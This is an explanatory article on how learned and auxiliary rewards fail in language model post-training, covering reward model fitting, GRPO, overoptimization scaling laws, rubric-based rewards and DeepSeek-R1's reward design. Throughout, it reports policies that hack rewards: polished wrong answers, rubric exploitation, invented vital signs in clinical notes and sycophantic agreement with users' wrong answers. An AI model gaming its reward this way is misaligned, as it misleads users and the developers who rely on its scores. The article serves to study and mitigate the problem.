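# How auxiliary and learned rewards fail when over-weighted in language model post-training

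## How reward signals are learned and combined in post-training

During pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is the further training that turns it into an assistant. Much of this training rates the model's responses with numbers called rewards and adjusts the model so that its responses receive higher rewards.

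Some rewards come from a fixed test, such as whether a response matches a known answer. Others come from a second model trained on human or AI judgments, and developers often add smaller terms for style, format or length. Each can improve a model in moderation, but if developers weight one too heavily or train on it for too long, the score can keep rising while the responses get worse.

### From demonstrations to rewards

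OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after a faulty update to ChatGPT, describes the two usual stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt and reward signals score them. Training then makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call the model in this second stage the policy because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

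The update depends on a response's advantage, which is how much better it scored than a baseline. Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, in proportion to the advantage, so responses above the baseline become more likely and those below it become less likely. Because reinforcement learning provides no ideal response to imitate, training can only shift probability among responses the policy already sometimes produces, and the reward determines which become common.

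The best-known early version appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to 33,000. A model fitted to the rankings then scored responses to 31,000 further prompts during reinforcement learning, so those prompts needed no human labels. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

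### Fitting a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that produces a score. The model learns from comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

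To get from pairs to scores, developers rely on a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The derivation given by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the assumption that every response has a hidden strength $p$, and that a judge prefers the first of two responses with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, gives

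$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores one response 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a labeler will prefer the first. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. If the labeler picked the first response, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap slightly. If the labeler picked the second, the loss is 1.31 and the update narrows the gap, with a gradient almost three times as large (0.73 against 0.27). Over many thousands of pairs, the scores move toward the values that best fit all the choices, including the inconsistent ones. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

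The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 are equivalent to 2 and 1. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also sets no maximum score, whereas a correctness test typically gives at most 1. Both properties matter when a developer adds a learned score to other rewards.

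The larger difficulty is that labelers see only a tiny fraction of possible responses. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ different ten-token sequences. This does little harm at the start of reinforcement learning, because the policy still writes much like the model that produced the labeled responses. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to extrapolate rather than interpolate (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*).

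Reward models with nearly the same test accuracy can still disagree about which response is best. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pre-training runs that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuning each five times. The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out comparisons. The smallest ones, for example, picked the preferred summary of a Reddit post 65.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet when choosing the best of sixteen candidate responses, two reward models from different pre-training runs disagreed more than half the time. Models from other runs also gave the winner a much lower score than the model that chose it did. Selecting by any noisy score would produce some of that drop, but models that shared a pre-training run with the selector scored the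 winner higher than models from other runs did, which suggests that related models share their errors. Disagreement grew as reinforcement learning went on.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more labels of the same kind would not remove the problem. With unlimited comparisons, training would find the reward model that best approximates human preferences over the starting model's responses. Once the policy has changed, a different reward model is generally the best approximation for its new responses. The same reward model would be best for both sets of responses if it could reproduce human preferences exactly, but few would assume that it can.

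The audit distribution is the fixed set of responses on which developers check a reward, and the policy-induced distribution is what the trained policy produces. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, the more strongly developers optimize, the more the policy's responses may differ from any that people labeled.

### The combined objective

Developers rarely want only one property from a response. They choose a main reward to carry the central objective of the run and add auxiliary rewards, which encourage a secondary property or supply extra signal. In a survey of the field, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, list auxiliary rewards for response length, format, style, grammar and progress through the steps of a solution. A process reward model, which scores each step instead of only the final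 answer, can supply the last of these. Current practice, they report, typically combines objectives in a fixed weighted sum. With the usual restraint on how far the policy may move, the quantity that training maximizes is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{main}}(x,y)+\sum_k w_k R_k(x,y)\Big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, $R_k$ is an auxiliary reward, and $w_k$ is the coefficient in front of it.

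The last term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. If the reference model produced a response 0.5% of the time and the policy now produces it 2% of the time, the log ratio is about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty subtracts about 0.14 from that response's reward.

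The penalty keeps the policy close to the responses the reward model was trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it does not correct the reward model's errors. A policy that stayed identical to the reference model also could not improve on it. How much true quality the penalty protects has to be measured experimentally.

The same kind of reward can be the main term in one training run and an auxiliary term in another. In InstructGPT, the learned reward was the main term. In mathematics training, the main term is often a verifiable reward, which is computed by a rule or test, such as a check against the known answer. A learned preference score may then be added as an auxiliary term. OpenAI describes a ChatGPT update that added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an existing "primary reward signal". Combining rewards is useful because a rule gives a firm basis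 and a learned score captures qualities that nobody can write down as a rule.

Older theory offers one safe way to add rewards, called potential-based shaping. Each step is rewarded by the change in some measure of progress. If the measure always ends at the same fixed value, these rewards add up to the same total whatever route the response takes, so they speed up learning without changing how complete responses rank. By contrast, a bonus for polish favors some complete responses over others, so it can change which response is best. Yang and colleagues warn that every added component gives the policy something new to exploit.

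### Advantage within a group

The objective leaves open what baseline a response should beat. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, estimates the baseline with an additional learned model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

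$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are correct, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is correct, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43, so the correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives more weight to prompts where the rewards vary little. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* discusses this side effect and proposals to drop the division. When all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so *OR Else* (2026) includes the small constant that implementers add to the denominator to avoid dividing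 by zero.

A GRPO advantage depends only on how a response's reward compares with the others in its group, so the best response in a poor group still gets a positive advantage. DeepSeek's experiments used groups of sixty-four. DeepSeek also moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss to avoid complicating the advantage calculation. The penalty is optional, and some recent work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits it.

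### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Training maximizes a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. To test how well the proxy performs, researchers compare it with a gold reward, a better standard not used in training. Concern about such proxies predates language models. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording of Goodhart's law, which Lambert traces to a 1996 essay by Hoskin, is that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

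Reward hacking is behavior that earns high reward through a flaw in the reward, without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as probability shifting toward responses that raise the proxy reward while lowering true quality. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's score. The model doesn't need to intend to cheat, because if such a response is sampled and scores well, the ordinary update makes it more common.

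Overoptimization is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. It is closely related to reward hacking, but a run can contain some hacked responses without having reached overoptimization if its average quality is still improving.

Overoptimization is different from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, under the same measure. An overoptimized policy may earn high proxy reward even on new prompts while its responses get worse. Testing it on new prompts with the same reward model would not reveal the problem, because the reward model itself is the flawed measure. The reverse happened in InstructGPT's supervised stage, where the model began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, as measured by its loss on held-out data, but further passes kept improving human preference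 ratings.

The standard remedy for overfitting is more examples of the same kind, while the remedies for overoptimization are a better reward, new labels on the policy's current responses, or stopping training earlier. Lambert considers overoptimization unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. The coverage argument supports a weaker claim, that the proxy and the goal must diverge somewhere, but a particular training run may end before reaching that point.

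### When a style bonus outweighs correctness

Suppose a prompt has one right answer and the policy produces two responses. Response A is correct and plain, with a main reward of 1 and a style reward of 0.2. Response B is wrong and polished, with a main reward of 0 and a style reward of 0.9. If the style reward has weight $w$, A earns $1+0.2w$ and B earns $0.9w$. B earns more when $0.7w > 1$, or when $w$ exceeds about 1.43.

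The KL penalty makes this sharp threshold gradual. If training reached the exact maximum of the combined objective, the odds of B against A would equal the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{(R_B-R_A)/\beta}$, where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards for A and B. With $\beta = 0.1$, this gives the following results.

| Style weight | Total for A | Total for B | Odds of B against A, relative to the reference model |
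|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.0015 times |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 times |
| 1.5 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.6 times |
| 2.0 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 55 times |

Doubling the weight from 1 to 2 makes the wrong answer dominant instead of rare, even though neither answer has changed. GRPO's advantages do not change gradually with the weight. In a group that contains only A and B, the better-scoring answer gets +1 and the other gets −1 whatever the gap between their scores, so the update already favors the wrong answer as strongly at a weight of 1.5 as at 2.

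A reward term can count for too much even when its written coefficient is small, because its influence depends on its effective weight, meaning how much it actually moves the training update. If the designer had scored style out of 10 instead of out of 1, the same two answers would have received 2 and 9, and the break-even weight would have been 0.143. A coefficient of 0.5 would have looked cautious but still given the wrong answer the higher reward.

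The balance between rewards can also change during training while their weights stay fixed. Suppose the style score has a weight of 1, and a correct answer with a style score of 0.2 competes with a wrong answer with a style score of 0.9. The correct answer gets the higher total reward, 1.2 against 0.9. But the correctness reward cannot exceed 1, while a learned style score can keep growing. If the model starts producing wrong answers with a style score of 1.5, they will get more reward than the correct answer. When a problem is so hard that every sampled answer is wrong, all the answers get the same correctness reward, so only the style score distinguishes them, however small its weight.

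According to *Lecture 9*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, reinforcement learning will always optimize whichever objective is easiest to improve. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb rather than a measured law. If it holds, a style term with a modest weight can dominate training because a polished style is easier to learn than difficult mathematics.

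## A reward model tested against a known standard

Human ratings are the obvious gold reward for detecting overoptimization, but differences in quality are often small, so researchers need many labels to measure each point and many points to fit a curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human labelers with a large reward model, which could score as many outputs as the experiments needed.

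### How the experiment worked

The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to score pairs of responses to the same prompt and recorded the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They collected 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Each proxy learned from the gold model's choices as an ordinary reward model learns from human choices.

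They then optimized against the proxies and used the gold model only to check the results. In the reinforcement learning runs, PPO updated the policy to raise its proxy score. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stayed fixed and produced n responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. As n grows, the selected responses move further from the policy's usual ones. Their KL divergence from the policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

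One set of runs varied the size of the proxy while the policy stayed at 1.2 billion parameters. Others varied the number of comparisons, the size of the policy (1.2 or 6 billion parameters) and the coefficient of the KL penalty, which was zero in all other runs.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

As optimization went on, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. These two curves fitted well:

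$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much the policy gains at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both are fitted and differ between methods and proxies. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

Suppose a reinforcement learning run has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$. The slope of the gold reward curve is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, which reaches zero when $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1=1$. The gold reward therefore peaks at $d=e$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4. It falls back to zero when $\log d=\alpha/\beta=2$, or $d=e^2$, where the KL divergence is about 55.

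| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.12 |
| 55 | 7.39 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes early, and the top of the curve is flat. A developer who stopped at a KL divergence of 20 would have lost only about a sixth of the best possible gain, but by 55 the policy would be no better than before training. With the same two coefficients, the best-of-n curve would peak at a KL divergence of 1 and return to zero at 4. The real coefficients differ between the methods, but reinforcement learning did take far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to raise the gold score, and also to lower it. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe for another.

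Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several against their data, so a good fit is weaker evidence that they are right. However, the best-of-n formula also predicted results outside the range used to choose it. They settled on it using at most 1,000 candidates, then found that it held for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

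Larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold reward began to fall. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed as proxy size increased, while $\beta$ fell steadily. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to about 20 and raise the best gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even large proxies did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

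Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall in gold score to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where a pattern that held for ordinary responses breaks down. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Responses with a proxy score 2 points above the mean will then have gold scores that average 1 point above the mean. Half of the apparent improvement is illusory, but a higher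 proxy score still means a higher gold score on average.

### The gold standard is also a model

One of the experiment's sample prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. That answer had a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model ranked a wrong answer above the right one. Gao and colleagues include the riddle to show that individual prompts do not follow the smooth average curve.

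The experiment measures how far a proxy differs from the gold model that labels its training data. In real training, the labels can also differ from what people want, for instance when labelers choose a response that only appears to do what they asked. Gao and colleagues say this error is the main thing their setup leaves out. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a proxy could track a gold model more closely than it would track people, and the experiment would understate the problem.

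### Whether a KL penalty helps

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Policies trained with different penalties followed the same gold curve, and stronger penalties made them stop at a lower KL divergence. In the worked example, a penalty that halted the policy at a KL divergence of 7.4 would help, but no more than ending the run there. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty's effect may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, so even their runs without a penalty were somewhat restrained.

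Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed mathematically in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but its true quality is no better than before training.

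Suppose the reference model produces a kind of worthless response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10,000. A policy that produces it once in a thousand times gains about 10 points of average reward. Since the other 99.9% of its responses can stay the same, its KL divergence is only about 0.006, and even a harsh penalty would subtract little from that gain. If instead the probability of a score $x$ fell off as $e^{-x}$, a score of 10,000 would be so rare that making it happen once in a thousand times would require a KL divergence of about 10.

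In theory, the outcome is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. When true quality also has no upper limit, the best policy can reach any level of quality if the penalty is weak enough. Gao and colleagues' falling curves suggest that errors in practice are not both light-tailed and independent, and Kwa and colleagues think they are not independent.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, built on models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, are heavy-tailed. The larger one gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model, which indicates light tails, although its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13, a very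 small gain for that much divergence.

The theorem describes a possible failure, which Kwa and colleagues did not find in these models. Training would also have to reach the dangerous policies, and Kwa and colleagues expect that training will more often increase both reward and KL divergence. A reward with a fixed maximum prevents this failure, which is another reason to prefer bounded scores when adding a learned reward to a correctness test.

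### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. At the exact maximum of a KL-penalized objective, a response's reward equals $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the penalty coefficient. DPO therefore uses the scaled log-ratio as the response's score and fits it to preference pairs with the same loss as an ordinary reward model.

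Lowering the loss makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, compared with the reference model. Training does not optimize the policy against a separate reward model, so one might expect overoptimization to disappear.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

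Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The data support a rise and a fall but don't determine the exact formula.

Performance declined less in larger policies here, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The results probably differ because the policy in direct alignment also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues had found larger reward models safer to optimize against.

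Because DPO exaggerates any preference for long responses in its data, Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length. The correction changed the win rate at each KL divergence but did not stop the decline, and they thought it might have made the decline worse. At low KL divergence, the corrected 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse than the ordinary one, although its win rates were higher when the comparison accounted for length. Length was therefore only one of the features the model had learned to exploit.

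### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offered one. They treat optimization as choosing from a pool of responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The choice can draw on $M$ comparisons and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most $K$. They prove that the average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

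$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to any one prompt. The $K$ term limits how strongly the policy can favor good responses. The $M$ term limits how well anyone can identify them. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the best of $N$ normally distributed values lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average.

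In the simplest case, where every response is relevant to every prompt, the gain is at most $4.2\sigma$ with 3,000 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ with 300,000, so a hundred times as many labels raise the maximum by about 24%. With 300,000 comparisons, allowing a KL divergence above about 13 cannot raise the maximum.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold reward. With enough noise to flip a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy, though, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well.

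The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. The paper leaves tests with policy training and human preferences to future work. The bound also levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. It limits how much a developer can gain from a given set of labels, but it does not predict how much harm further optimization will do.

### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

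A reward model can be wrong about many responses without doing much damage. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) argues that errors among the highest-scoring responses drive overoptimization. The argument starts from the exact maximum of the KL-penalized objective, where the odds of a response grow exponentially with its proxy reward, as in the style-bonus example.

If proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, about 63% of the optimized policy's responses come from the tenth with the highest proxy scores, and less than 1% come from the bottom half. A proxy could therefore completely scramble the ranking of the worst responses with almost no effect on the trained policy.

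Now suppose the proxy ranks the bottom half correctly but reverses the top half, so a response of median quality gets the highest score. Light optimization still helps, because it moves the policy out of the bottom half. Strong optimization concentrates the policy on median responses, which are no better than the starting policy's average. This is the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

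But if the proxy reverses the order of only the top tenth of responses, the policy ends up at the 90th percentile, still a large improvement. Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to tell excellent responses from great ones. Their formula suggests that this failure does relatively little harm, and that the serious damage comes when poor or mediocre responses reach the top of the proxy's ranking.

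Their remedy uses rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For a medical question, naming the right diagnosis might carry a high weight and mentioning the usual treatment a low one. Zhang and colleagues improved each rubric in rounds. They scored a pool of strong responses from other models, gave the top two to GPT-4.1, and asked it to turn the differences into new or sharper criteria.

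Zhang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and compared it with a stronger version of the same model. On health questions, training with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone gave a win rate of 21.7%, below the 25.8% from imitating strong responses. Refining the rubrics on four pairs of excellent and varied responses raised the win rate to 34.4%. In finance, the same refinement raised it from 37.2% to 49.6%. They report that refinement also reduced overoptimization in longer runs.

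GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won, so the win rates partly measure agreement with GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both tasks to keep differences between two judges from confusing the comparison. Scores also rose from 0.30 to 0.35 on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by experts.

### When a policy exploits a rubric

Explicit criteria fail in two ways, although they look harder to exploit than a single learned score. The judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. A stronger judge helps with the first problem but not the second.

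*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates careless checking from gaps in the rubric, using a medical training run that already had a strong judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the trained model's responses with those of the original model. The panel favored the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but favored the original model on 78.4% when it did not. Because the same class of judges reached opposite verdicts, careless checking cannot be the main explanation. The policy had learned to satisfy the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric did not mention. The judges' overall opinion is not a ground truth for medical answers either, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be noise.

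In ordinary training, several of a judge's biases act at once, so it is hard to tell what a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in the judge so they can study how easily a policy discovers each one, how much it gains by exploiting it, and when the exploitation begins. Like Gao and colleagues' gold model, the planted biases give the experimenters a standard they know in advance.

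Developers can also change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of criteria at each training step so that the policy's target varies. Its tests grade responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, though the paper does not treat the stronger judge as ground truth. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in rubrics before reinforcement learning starts. Dropping criteria at random may stop a policy from relying too heavily on any one of them, but it cannot add missing criteria. Repair is therefore the more direct remedy when the rubric is incomplete, as in the medical run.

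### Ensembles, cautious selection and better-placed labels

A reward model ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the average or the lowest score. Suppose three models give an honest response scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and give a hacked one 3.0, 0.2 and 0.4. The hacked response has the higher average, 1.2 to 1.0, but the honest one has the higher minimum, 0.9 to 0.2. If all three models had mistakenly scored the hacked response near 3, it would score higher under both rules.

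Reward models from the same pre-training run tend to share errors, so an ensemble should combine models from different runs. Even these ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", as the title of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper states. Models trained on the same preference data can all learn the same errors from it, and each extra model increases the compute needed for scoring.

Another approach is to keep the flawed reward model but rely on it less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n sampling to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The top score is more likely to be a mistake when there are more candidates. Soft best-of-n sampling picks each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its proxy score. With $\lambda=1$,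 a response scored 2 is chosen over one scored 1 about 73% of the time instead of always. With $\lambda=0$, the scores have no effect.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one peak or trough as selection grows stronger. If there is a peak, their HedgeTune algorithm finds it using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. In one test, they made the proxy wrong about only the top 5% of responses. With around 50 or more candidates, well-tuned soft selection then earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n sampling. If the proxy is always at odds with the true reward, the best setting is to ignore it. These methods choose among finished responses and leave the trained policy unchanged. Tuning them requires some true scores, or substitute scores from a better judge.

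The usual remedy during training is to collect fresh labels on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If training is split into $k$ rounds that each cover a distance $d/k$, and the coefficients stay the same across rounds, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d\log k$. In the earlier example, splitting the run to the peak into two rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.36 to about 2.30. This is an extrapolation from single-round runs, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

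Fresh labels are expensive, so it matters which responses receive them. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that labeling a model's typical responses can miss the rare ones that optimization will later make common. Their method, envelope sampling, starts from the policy produced by optimizing against the current judge, then considers every corrected reward within a set distance of that judge. It gives each response the highest probability it would have after optimizing any of those rewards, rescales these values to add up to 1, and samples from the result. This gives more weight to responses that are rare under the judge-optimized policy.

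The researchers tested the method on a model that writes clinical notes from transcripts of doctor's appointments. The judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes with invented readings. A second model revised the judge's rubric using eight labeled notes, and the researchers trained the note-writer against the revised judge. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, and the quality score was 0.651. When the eight notes were typical ones, the share rose to 19.8% and the quality score fell to 0.563. When envelope sampling chose the notes, the share fell to 1.0% and the quality score was 0.658.

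In a second experiment, the model answered trivia questions after a user had voiced a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreeing with the user. Optimizing against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. The researchers allowed only two answers to each question and calculated the optimized policy exactly, so the experiment isolates the effect of label choice but provides little evidence about ordinary training.

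In the clinical experiment, envelope sampling prevented serious harm but scored only 0.007 higher on quality than the untrained model. GPT-5.6 Terra, rather than physicians, supplied the labels and the quality scores. The method's guarantee also assumes that the original judge is fairly close to the truth. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually cannot verify this.

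## DeepSeek-R1's preference reward and language reward

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. During development, a learned reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming, so DeepSeek used that reward only briefly. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this reward and a second one that encouraged the model to reason in a single language. DeepSeek measured the loss in performance from the language reward and accepted it.

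### The rewards in the final stage

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. Training gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, because it had found that such models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training and took a lot of computation to retrain. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions.

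To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples of reasoning and other tasks, and then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward for this last stage as

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

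The reasoning term is the sum of correctness and format rewards that R1-Zero used. The general term adds a format reward to a reward model's score for helpfulness or safety. The language term measures how consistently the model reasons in one language. The formula has no coefficients on these three terms.

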